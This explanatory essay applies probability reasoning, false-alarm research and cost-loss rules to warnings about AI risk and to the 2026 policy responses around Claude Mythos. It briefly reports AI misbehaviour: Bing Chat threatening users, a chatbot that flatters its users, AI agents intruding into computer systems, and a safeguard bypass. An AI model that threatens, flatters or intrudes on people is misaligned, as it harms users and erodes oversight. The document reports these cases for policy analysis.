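Sorting past warnings by outcome is mainly useful for judging the next one. The reader still has to combine that record with the new evidence, and probability theory is one way to do it. The arithmetic takes only a few lines, but choosing the numbers to put into it is much harder.

### Base rates, likelihood ratios and calibration

The base rate of an event is how often it happens in a group of similar cases. It gives a starting probability before anyone looks at the details. If two in every hundred claims of some kind have proved true, the starting probability for the latest one is about 2%, however vivid it is.

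Warnings often compare a risk with its base rate without giving the base rate. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives an example in which the temperature falls to 0°F or below on 400 of every 10,000 winter nights, and tonight's forecast puts the chance at 35%. The cold will probably not come, but its odds are about thirteen times greater than usual, which sounds close to certain. In March 2026, Axios reported a private warning that large cyberattacks were "much more likely in 2026". That warning also left out the base rate. If the usual chance in a year is 1%, an attack could be ten times more likely and still have only a 10% chance of happening.

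Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the evidence is irrelevant. Bayes' rule combines the two:

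new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. If they give a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, it rains on about thirty of them. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful, since someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but can't tell anyone which days will be wet. Checking calibration also takes many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated person gave ten separate alarms a 40% chance each, from two to six of them would come true about nine times in ten. Few people have made enough dated forecasts about AI alarms for anyone to tell whether they are well calibrated.

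### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. A developer claims that its new model can break into well-defended company networks that existing tools cannot get into. Before the announcement, a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model like this poses such a danger.

The reader then estimates that the developer would make this announcement 80% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it were not, because the developer welcomes the publicity either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2. If ten of 100 such models are dangerous, the developer would raise the alarm about eight of those ten and 36 of the other 90. Eight of the 44 alarms, or 18%, would be right.

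| Evidence (all numbers invented) | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 0.11 | 10% |
| The company's announcement | 2 | 0.22 | 18% |
| A government test confirms the claim | 5 | 1.11 | 53% |
| Sceptics partly reproduce the attack with an older model | 0.6 | 0.67 | 40% |

The government test has a ratio of 5 because the reader expects it to confirm 75% of real dangers and 15% of imaginary ones. Any test can be wrong. For example, one run on an undefended practice network can exaggerate a danger.

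The sceptics' result lowers the probability because the claim was that existing tools could not do this. Partial success with an older model is more likely if the developer overstated the novelty (60%) than if it did not (36%). If the claim had been only that AI models can break into such networks, the same result would have raised the probability. A reader therefore has to write down the exact claim before choosing a ratio.

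The three ratios multiply to 6 in any order, so the order of the evidence doesn't matter. The result depends heavily on the starting probability. With the same evidence, a reader who starts at 2% ends at 11%, and one who starts at 30% ends at 72%. The ratios are guesses too. If the government test deserved a ratio of 3, the final figure in the example would be 29%, and with a ratio of 8 it would be 52%. A fair summary would be "somewhere between 30% and 50%".

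Specialists also start from different probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Members of the two groups could accept the same test, give it the same ratio and still reach very different probabilities, without either making a mistake. But both should move in the same direction. If one becomes more worried and the other less, they disagree about what the test measured, and they can investigate that.

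### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying ratios works only if each piece of evidence adds something to the ones before it. Once a company has made an announcement, newspapers will repeat it whether or not it is true, so an article that only repeats it has a ratio of 1.

Suppose the reader in the example sees the announcement and two such articles, and wrongly gives each of the three a ratio of 2. The odds rise from 0.11 to 0.89, and the probability from 10% to 47%, when the right answer is still 18%. After ten such articles, the mistaken probability would be above 99%. An article that contains a reporter's own test or a new document should get a ratio for that part alone.

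In September 2026 a single Politico poll led to at least three different headlines. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said below its headline that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk". The summary of Interia's Polish article, *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*, said that 63% saw a serious threat, but according to its text that total included 26% who called the threat moderate, along with about 20% who saw a significant risk and 17% who thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. Two days after the first of these reports, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) presented an opinion about risk as an emotion. Someone who saw all three might think that several surveys had found a rising panic.

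The Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September is weak evidence about the danger itself, because most of the public learned about the danger from the same companies and researchers. Of the 1,277 American adults polled, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Treating the companies' warnings and the public's worry as separate evidence therefore probably counts some of the same evidence twice.

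Evidence can also partly overlap. When American officials met bank chiefs about Claude Mythos Preview, they had already heard from Anthropic. Such a meeting should be weighed by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false, *given that the company had already briefed the officials*. That ratio is probably only slightly above 1. Rebuttals should be weighed the same way.

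### Commercial motives and costly acts

A commercial motive weakens an announcement as evidence because it makes a company more likely to raise an alarm when there is no danger. To use invented numbers again, a laboratory with nothing to sell might announce 80% of real dangers and 10% of imaginary ones, for a ratio of 8. A company that profits from the attention might announce 80% and 40%, which gives the ratio of 2 in the example. If a company would make the announcement whether or not the danger was real, the ratio is 1, and the announcement should not change readers' estimate of the danger.

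Even so, the announcement would be evidence against the danger only if the company were more likely to raise the alarm when the danger is imaginary than when it is real. This could happen if developers with dangerous models kept quiet to avoid regulation while those with unremarkable models boasted. A critic who believes this needs to argue for it, not just point out that the company makes money.

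The strength of the motive is also open to dispute. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's restriction of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and that OpenAI restricted a security tool of its own soon afterwards. Altman runs a rival company, so his remark deserves as much skepticism as Anthropic's announcement. The article also casts doubt on whether fear helps sales, citing an NBC poll from March in which 57% of respondents said the risks of AI were not worth the benefits. If alarms drive customers away, companies have less reason to raise false ones. But investors and corporate security teams may find a frightening model more attractive than the public does.

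An act that costs a company something, such as turning away paying customers, can be stronger evidence than anything it says. But the act supports the company's warning only if a company that did not believe the warning would be less likely to act the same way. Suppose a developer would give up a year's revenue from a model in 40% of cases where the danger was real and 10% of cases where it was not. The act would be four times as likely if the danger was real, a ratio of 4. If the developer lacked the computing power to serve those customers anyway, it would often hold the model back in either case, and the ratio would fall towards 1. The reported shortage of computing power therefore matters a great deal in judging Anthropic's restraint over Mythos.

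A personal sacrifice is better evidence that someone believes a claim than that the claim is true. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives and insisted that his post was not a marketing ploy. Interia reports that some commentators were unconvinced. His denial is almost no evidence of sincerity, because a marketer would say the same. His resignation is much better evidence that he meant it, but sincere people are often wrong, so the resignation should raise the probability of the danger by less than it raises the probability that he believes in it.

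### Which earlier cases to count

The 10% in the example was invented. A real starting probability has to come from a reference class, the group of earlier cases that a reader treats as similar to the new one. For AI alarms that group is tiny, and the probability depends heavily on which cases the reader includes.

The probability also depends on whether a danger counts as real once a model is shown to have the claimed ability, or only once criminals have used it to do severe damage. Outsiders have confirmed at least part of the claimed ability for two of the seven withheld models compared earlier. GPT-2 wrote news stories that readers believed, and Mythos built working exploits. Nobody has confirmed that criminals used any of the seven to do severe damage, though it is too early to judge the models from 2026. The same list can therefore make alarms look fairly reliable or completely unfounded,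 depending on the standard used.

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how little we can conclude from so few cases. It estimates the chance that the next case will be a success by adding one to the number of past successes, adding two to the number of cases, and dividing the first total by the second. This prevents a short run of failures from giving a probability of zero. For example, if none of seven warnings had come true, the estimate for the eighth would be 1 in 9, or 11%. Dropping the three voice-cloning models as irrelevant would raise it to 1 in 6, or 17%. Keeping them and adding one warning that did come true would raise it to 2 in 10, or 20%.

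A wider class has more cases, but they resemble the new one less. Including the year 2000 computer problem, or every scare about a new technology, would give a steadier number that is less relevant to AI. There is no neutral formula for choosing a class, so it is sensible to try several. The choice doesn't matter much if the conclusion holds in all of them, but if the conclusion changes, the record doesn't settle the question.

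The record of weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones. GPT-2 could write a plausible paragraph but could not break into computer systems, while Mythos could. A reader who bases the probability for Mythos on what happened after GPT-2 ignores the most important difference between them.

One objection is that this argument can excuse any failed warning. New models are usually stronger than old ones, so a person who has been wrong five times can always say that the sixth model is different. If no failure can count against the warnings, the record can't be evidence for them either.

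This reply is right about people who use the argument only after a warning has failed. But the argument is legitimate if they say beforehand which measured ability makes the new model different, and what result would show that the difference did not matter. OpenAI did part of this in November 2019, when it predicted that misuse would grow as language models became more reliable. Anyone who sets aside failed warnings about weaker models must also set aside the successful ones.

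Even when a developer's old models are irrelevant, how accurately it described them still matters. A developer that overstated its last three results will probably overstate the next one. That record belongs in the likelihood ratio for its announcement, while how earlier models turned out belongs in the starting probability. Keeping the two separate lets a reader distrust a company's statements without concluding that its new model must be harmless.

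### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

A reader who does this arithmetic will discount a source that has often been wrong. Many people worry that the public discounts such sources too readily and will ignore an important warning.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this in the laboratory and collected the experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Volunteers received a series of warnings that an electric shock was coming, and could act to protect themselves. In one version they had three minutes to act, but most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz used the term "false alarm effect" for the credibility a warning loses after an earlier threat fails to occur. He also tested whether explaining the cause of a false alarm could restore that credibility. The effect is relatively easy to produce in a laboratory, because one source repeats one threat and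 there is little else to distract the volunteers.

Tornado warnings provide real-world evidence. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms, adjusting for other differences between the tornadoes. Where the share was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much areas typically differ), tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more.

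If forecasters issued fewer warnings, they would miss more tornadoes or give people less time to shelter. They have still adopted "a higher threshold for warning", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, and Simmons told the newspaper he saw merit in reducing false alarms. But his study with Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice lead to roughly equal numbers of casualties, so trading one for the other would not save lives.

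In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people, within a month of severe weather, what they did when they heard the siren, which casualty figures do not show. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or otherwise protect themselves, yet they did not seem to know that their county had more. Nearly 65% of respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. People may learn from experience without keeping count, or these counties may differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about the result and noted that most earlier research on hazards had found no such effect.

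A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find it either. In a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, the actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person had taken protective action. People guessed that 39% of warnings were false, far below the true figure, and those who guessed higher were slightly *more* likely to have acted. This may be because people who follow warnings closely both notice the false ones and take shelter. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen next time, though 38% said they would second-guess the next warning. The survey relies on people's own reports, some of which describe what they expected to do.

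False alarms may therefore do serious harm, but the evidence is too mixed to be sure. The effect may also depend on the kind of false alarm, since a faulty siren is easier to dismiss than a storm that passed nearby. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that in the American town of Carnation, where an evacuation alarm had repeatedly gone off for no reason, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else came.

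### Stating the probability

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested whether a warning works better if it includes a probability. Students played the manager of a road company through 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. For students who received advice, a computer recommended salting each night that the chance of freezing reached a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on their group. These thresholds produced false alarm rates from 68% down to 53%. Half of the advised students also saw the probability of freezing.

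Among the 354 students in the analysis, seeing the probability helped more than reducing false alarms did. With the advice threshold at the ideal 20%, students who didn't see the probability had an expected cost of about $1,050 a night, compared with $991 for those who did. Perfect choices would have cost $920, so seeing the probability removed almost half of the avoidable loss. It also made students more likely to follow the advice. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which reduced false alarms from 64% to 60%, made no significant difference.

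Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions. This may be why Lim and colleagues list the experiment among studies that found no false alarm effect, while LeClerc considers it the first controlled demonstration of one in weather decisions. Students trusted advice with fewer false alarms slightly more, even when its threshold was so high that following it would have cost them the most. A warner who wants to be trusted may therefore be tempted to stay silent too often.

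Seeing a low probability can lead people to do nothing even when acting is worthwhile, which is a drawback when judging rare disasters. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of freezing was around 20% and salting was still worthwhile, people who saw the probability salted less than people who saw only a temperature.

### How far this carries over to AI

The advice to state a probability probably applies best to AI alarms, because it depends on how people use numbers and not on anything specific to ice. The casualty figures apply least well. Tornado warnings come from a public agency with nothing to sell, give people something obvious to do, and prove right or wrong within hours, while AI alarms usually come from companies or their critics, offer most people no way to protect themselves, and may stay unresolved for years. Forecasters can also count their false alarms because sheltering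 from a tornado does not stop it, whereas fixing a software flaw can prevent the attack, which makes a false alarm hard to tell from a success.

Recent polls do not suggest that Americans have stopped listening. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. The share who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% to 39% in a month. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had declined, and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* gives the figure as 27%. People can believe in a danger while distrusting the company that warns of it. However, none of these polls separated the effect of past alarms from those of job losses, cheating or the hacks of that summer.

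Experiments on AI warnings are few and test something slightly different. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes one in which some people saw a banner warning that a chatbot tended to flatter its users. The clearer warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had little effect on how far people followed its advice. As in the road-salting experiment, the trust people reported did not reliably predict their behavior.

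Arguments can move people much further, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about a book on human extinction through AI. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. A person who made that change would be treating the event as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them.

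The experts may have been stubborn, but they had probably heard most of the arguments before, and someone who has already taken an argument into account should not count it again. The audience had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, so the result is little evidence about the public. It also covers only a first hearing. Nobody appears to have run the best experiment for testing whether failed alarms make people ignore later ones, which would show people a series of AI alarms, let some of them fail, and measure whether people act on the next one.

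## Choosing a policy response before the evidence is complete

An official who puts the chance of harm at 40%, as in the worked example, still has to decide what to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government may entrench measures that don't work if it acts too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

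Officials faced this problem in April 2026, when coordinated disclosure kept most of the evidence about Claude Mythos Preview private for months. Anthropic soon predicted that similar models would be widely available within a year. On that timeline, waiting for the evidence would have used up much of the time left to prepare.

### The cost and loss rule

The simplest decision rule is to act when:

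probability of harm > cost of the measure ÷ loss it would prevent

If the loss is 100, in any unit, a measure costing 5 is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 5%, and a measure costing 60 only when that probability is above 60%. At 40%, the official should take the first measure and reject the second. The 20% threshold in the road-salting experiment came from the same rule.

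Few measures would prevent the whole loss. Suppose that restricting a model costs 30 but stops only half the damage, because criminals can use a copy or a rival model instead. The measure then prevents a loss of 50, so the threshold for adopting it rises from 30% to 60%.

Uncertainty about the probability of harm often matters less than people expect. Suppose the harm would cost 100 and its probability is somewhere between 30% and 50%. A measure that would prevent it is worth taking if it costs 5, but not if it costs 60. The exact probability matters only for measures that cost between 30 and 50.

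The rule leaves out the value of waiting for information. Suppose a permanent measure costs 30 and would prevent the whole loss. At a 40% chance that the danger is real, the rule favours adopting it now. But if a reliable test will settle the question within a month, an official who waits pays the 30 only if the test confirms the danger, so the expected cost is 12 if no harm comes first. Waiting is better unless a real danger has more than about a 64% chance of striking within the month.

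A temporary measure can also provide protection while the test is run. If a month's protection causes a loss of 5, the expected total loss is 17, which is better than waiting unprotected once the chance of harm within the month (if the danger is real) exceeds about 18%. All these numbers are invented, but they show why an official might reasonably accept a temporary restriction and reject the same restriction if it were permanent. The comparison also depends on somebody running the test, because an official who waits without asking for one learns very little.

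Irreversible harm is harder to fit into the rule, which treats every loss as a sum of money that people could recover from losing. Nobody can make stolen medical records private again, for example. Regulations can be hard to reverse too, because agencies hire staff and companies build their business around them. The rule also leaves out who loses and who benefits. A developer that withholds a model takes most of the loss, while the benefit goes mainly to people who will never know that someone would have attacked them.

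### Measures from cheap to drastic

| Measure | Main costs | How easily a government can undo it | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the developer for its evidence | Staff time, some risk of leaks | Very easily | After almost any credible alarm |
| Independent testing | Experts, computing, perhaps a short delay | Very easily | When the claim is specific enough to test |
| Warning exposed sectors | Precautions that may prove unnecessary, market losses | It can correct a warning but not recall it | When the people warned can do something useful |
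| Temporary access limits | Lost sales, and defenders who lose a tool | Easily, if the limit has an end date | When harm could come before better evidence does |
| Licensing | Delay for every developer, a permanent agency | Slowly, often only through a new law | When the danger will recur with many models |
| Ban | The loss of everything useful the model does | The law can change, but lost research and customers may not return | When the likely loss is enormous and nothing milder would prevent it |

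The order is only approximate, since a careless public warning can do more harm than a short, well-designed access limit. The first two measures also improve the estimate on which every later decision depends, a benefit the rule does not include.

### What governments did after the Mythos announcement

The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve began by warning bank chiefs at a meeting on the day of the announcement, when at least some of what the authorities knew came from Anthropic's own briefings. More than a week later, security experts were still divided over whether the model was a major break from earlier ones, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. The warning was still defensible because it took little effort and banks could respond by checking their systems and installing fixes faster.

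Britain had better evidence, because its AI Security Institute published its own tests of the model in April. British regulators put the model on the agenda of existing meetings and issued their formal statement in May.

The European Union already had rules that could produce evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) scored governments on 15 such rules, including requirements to register models, assess their risks and report incidents. In February 2025, they counted nine as fully adopted in the EU, mostly through its AI Act of 2024, and one each in Britain and the United States. An advantage of writing general rules before an alarm is that they can't be a reaction to it, as the Act could not have been to Mythos.

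American federal testing depended on voluntary agreements. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a government testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to new models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Officials could therefore learn whether an alarm was justified without the public finding out.

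### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the American rule that journalists most often connect with Mythos. Tom's Hardware called the connection clear in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, while The Decoder said only that the debate over Mythos had probably helped shape the order. The order does not name any model, but a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described systems that find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help. Anthropic describes Mythos in very similar terms.

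The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other "trusted partners", which the government helps to pick. Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

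Earlier drafts had gone further. One early draft would have made the review compulsory, and a later one allowed 90 days for it, according to Tom's Hardware. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that industry representatives had argued the longer review would slow releases.

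Some people who wanted action on AI were not sorry when the order seemed dead. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that two well-known commentators on AI policy, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, thought this scheme was probably worse than nothing. Mowshowitz found that plausible because so little deliberation had gone into the scheme. Their objection illustrates the risk of acting too early, and people can share it without doubting the danger.

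The order also partly restored measures that Trump had removed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 had included some similar tasks, and Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, 17 months before the government hurried to create the new measures.

The White House said it had met the 1 August deadline for the testing framework. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that doesn't explain why the public cannot read the procedure.

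In October, Mingyan Liu identified a related weakness in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with technical expertise can catch its mistakes. She proposed that research centres already doing secret work for the Defense Department check the assessments. She also wanted published criteria for trusted partners, since none existed. Her plan would add time and cost, but it would give the public some reason to believe a classified result.

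The Congressional Research Service also noted that developers can refuse to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It said that storing sensitive details of many models in government systems could attract attackers, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

### A restriction imposed and lifted

The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out compulsory licensing. According to Greenberg Traurig, the suspension was the first known time the US had used export controls in this way. Officials acted on the Amazon researchers' report, and Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

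The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome of Anthropic's dispute with the government a "fragile truce".

The restriction may have been justified when it was imposed, even though it was later lifted. By then Anthropic had made security commitments and added a new classifier. If officials thought the bypass might expose far more of the model's ability, a short suspension could have met the cost and loss rule on 12 June but not by the end of the month. However, they never published the probability, the loss they feared or the result that would end the suspension, so outsiders cannot tell whether they made that calculation or only reacted to an alarming report.

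The suspension also shows why "voluntary" can be misleading, since a developer that has seen the government take a rival's model offline may not feel free to refuse a request for access. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, warned that letting officials help choose a model's first users could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware noted that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued to overturn the label.

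### The accord and the encryption warning

In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House on controlling their most capable models. On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

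One purpose of the controls is to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". This purpose fits the summer's intrusions by AI agents better than the April warning about human hackers. None of the accord's deadlines had passed by early December, so it was still a set of promises.

A new alarm began the same week, on 2 December, when the NSA and two other offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). They said jointly that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA separately urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by future quantum computers. That night, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare and others urged organisations generally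 to switch "as soon as possible".

Nobody published the discoveries, and the joint statement did not identify the affected systems. The Reuters report *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) could not reconcile the joint statement with the NSA's description of the threat as "significant". The two may be compatible, since a threat can be significant for military networks without being immediate or widespread. The loss is also much larger for a network whose secrets must stay safe for decades, so a lower probability of loss is enough to justify action there.

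This case suits the cost and loss rule unusually well because organisations already had a reason to switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency had advised them to complete early migration by January 2031, and about 70% of British internet traffic had post-quantum protection, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026). Organisations therefore need to decide only whether the new alarm justifies the extra cost of switching sooner.

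Hurrying still has risks. Two days before the warning, Anthropic had announced a discovery about post-quantum cryptography itself. The company and outside cryptographers said the discovery had little practical impact, but if researchers later find a more serious weakness, some organisations may have to switch again. Organisations would therefore be wise to choose systems whose encryption method is easy to replace.

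The warning also cost more than its place in the table suggests. Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell to a two-year low, while shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose more than 13% in early trading. Investors could react at once, but engineers had little to work with because the joint statement gave companies no timetable or technical requirements (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026).

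### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should have before making rules for AI. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which Casper and colleagues quote and criticise. Bommasani's group argued that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. They called for a classification of the risks, research on how much AI adds to each, a list of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to conditions.

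The second item is marginal risk, the danger beyond what existing tools create. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand this risk. That demand is reasonable for a restriction on a particular model, because restricting one tool achieves little if others do the same job. But the evidence can take months to gather. Two months after Mythos was announced, Epoch AI still could not tell how far the model had advanced in finding flaws.

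Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. They add that there is no record of a new danger until it first causes harm. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. They also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which demanded more research as a way to delay regulation.

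Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits *what* developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits *how* they do it. In food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registration, risk reports and incident reports would produce the missing evidence.

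The two sides are therefore closer than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani's group also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues say it gave regulators no particular role in these. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether governments should require such reporting now.

Some of the arguments against Bommasani's group are weaker. Casper and colleagues say that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Readers should have been told about those ties, but the ties don't make the article's argument wrong. The tobacco comparison shows that people can misuse calls for evidence, but it doesn't show that Bommasani's group did. Tobacco companies played down the danger of their product, whereas an AI developer that raises an alarm may be exaggerating the danger of its own. Compulsory disclosure would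 help in either case, so the proposal to require it is stronger than the tobacco comparison used to support it.

The main objection to the proposal itself is its cost. Casper and colleagues answer that process rules are much lighter than substantive ones, and that the largest developers have already promised to take the most burdensome measures on the list. They call the risk from unnecessary registration paperwork "practically negligible" next to the dangers of AI. But a measure's cost should be compared with the harm it would prevent, rather than with all the harm AI could do. Registration costs so little that it is probably justified anyway. A compulsory test before release is harder to classify as either kind of rule, because it acts as a substantive one if the developer has to wait for the government's approval.

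They reply to the worry that reporting rules would lead to harsher rules by saying this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. That seems too optimistic about governments, since an agency with new powers may also look for ways to use them. Still, keeping information from a government is a poor way to prevent it from overreacting to an alarm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, also asks policymakers to set up reporting systems for developers in order to generate evidence.

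### Whether alarm protects the largest developers

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests instead of the public's. Critics of AI alarms suspect that large developers frighten governments into adopting rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, has accused Anthropic of this.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, make a similar argument from a very different political position. They describe public anxiety about AI as a moral panic, in which society treats a group or thing as far more threatening than the harm it does would justify. Authorities usually direct such panics at outsiders, but here, they argue, AI companies are spreading fear of their own technology. They say that licensing, thresholds based on computing power and expensive compliance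 procedures may then protect established laboratories from smaller developers and open-source projects, depending on how governments design the rules.

OpenAI's conduct partly supports the charge. On the day Trump signed the order, the company called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits. The Decoder wrote that the proposal probably reflected both real safety concerns and business interests, since such tests would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market.

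The events of 2026 fit the charge less well. After Anthropic raised the alarm over Mythos, the government took Anthropic's own new models offline. The final executive order created no licence that small companies might struggle to get. Large developers also evidently wanted different things. Executives reportedly lobbied to weaken the order, and Mowshowitz writes that people credited Sacks and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is a large developer, with nearly stopping it. Altman said it got "the balance right", according to TechRadar's *New Trump executive order requests AI companies 'voluntarily' allow the White House*, although his company wanted stricter rules.

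A rule could also exempt small developers by requiring government tests only for models above a high threshold of ability, which few small companies could reach. Luccioni and LaCroix object that thresholds go out of date, and say that the one in Biden's order, which was based on computing power, did so almost as soon as it took effect. A threshold based on tested ability should last longer, though someone would still have to update the test.

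The trusted-partner scheme may be more likely than licensing to give some companies an unfair advantage. Companies that get a powerful model early can find flaws in their own products before competitors can, and the government helps choose these companies without published criteria. Small firms could fall behind even though no law excludes them.

A danger can be real even if a rule to address it would help large companies. Safety rules often cost small firms more relative to their size, but some are still worth having. A government can reduce this burden by paying for the tests itself and publishing what a developer must do to pass.

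### Commitments fixed in advance

Governments and developers can make some of these decisions before the next alarm. An advance commitment, also called an if-then commitment, states what someone will do if a model shows a particular ability. It needs a trigger, a test for the trigger, a body responsible for deciding, and an expiry date. Developers' published safety frameworks are a partial example. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, but most such efforts remain voluntary.

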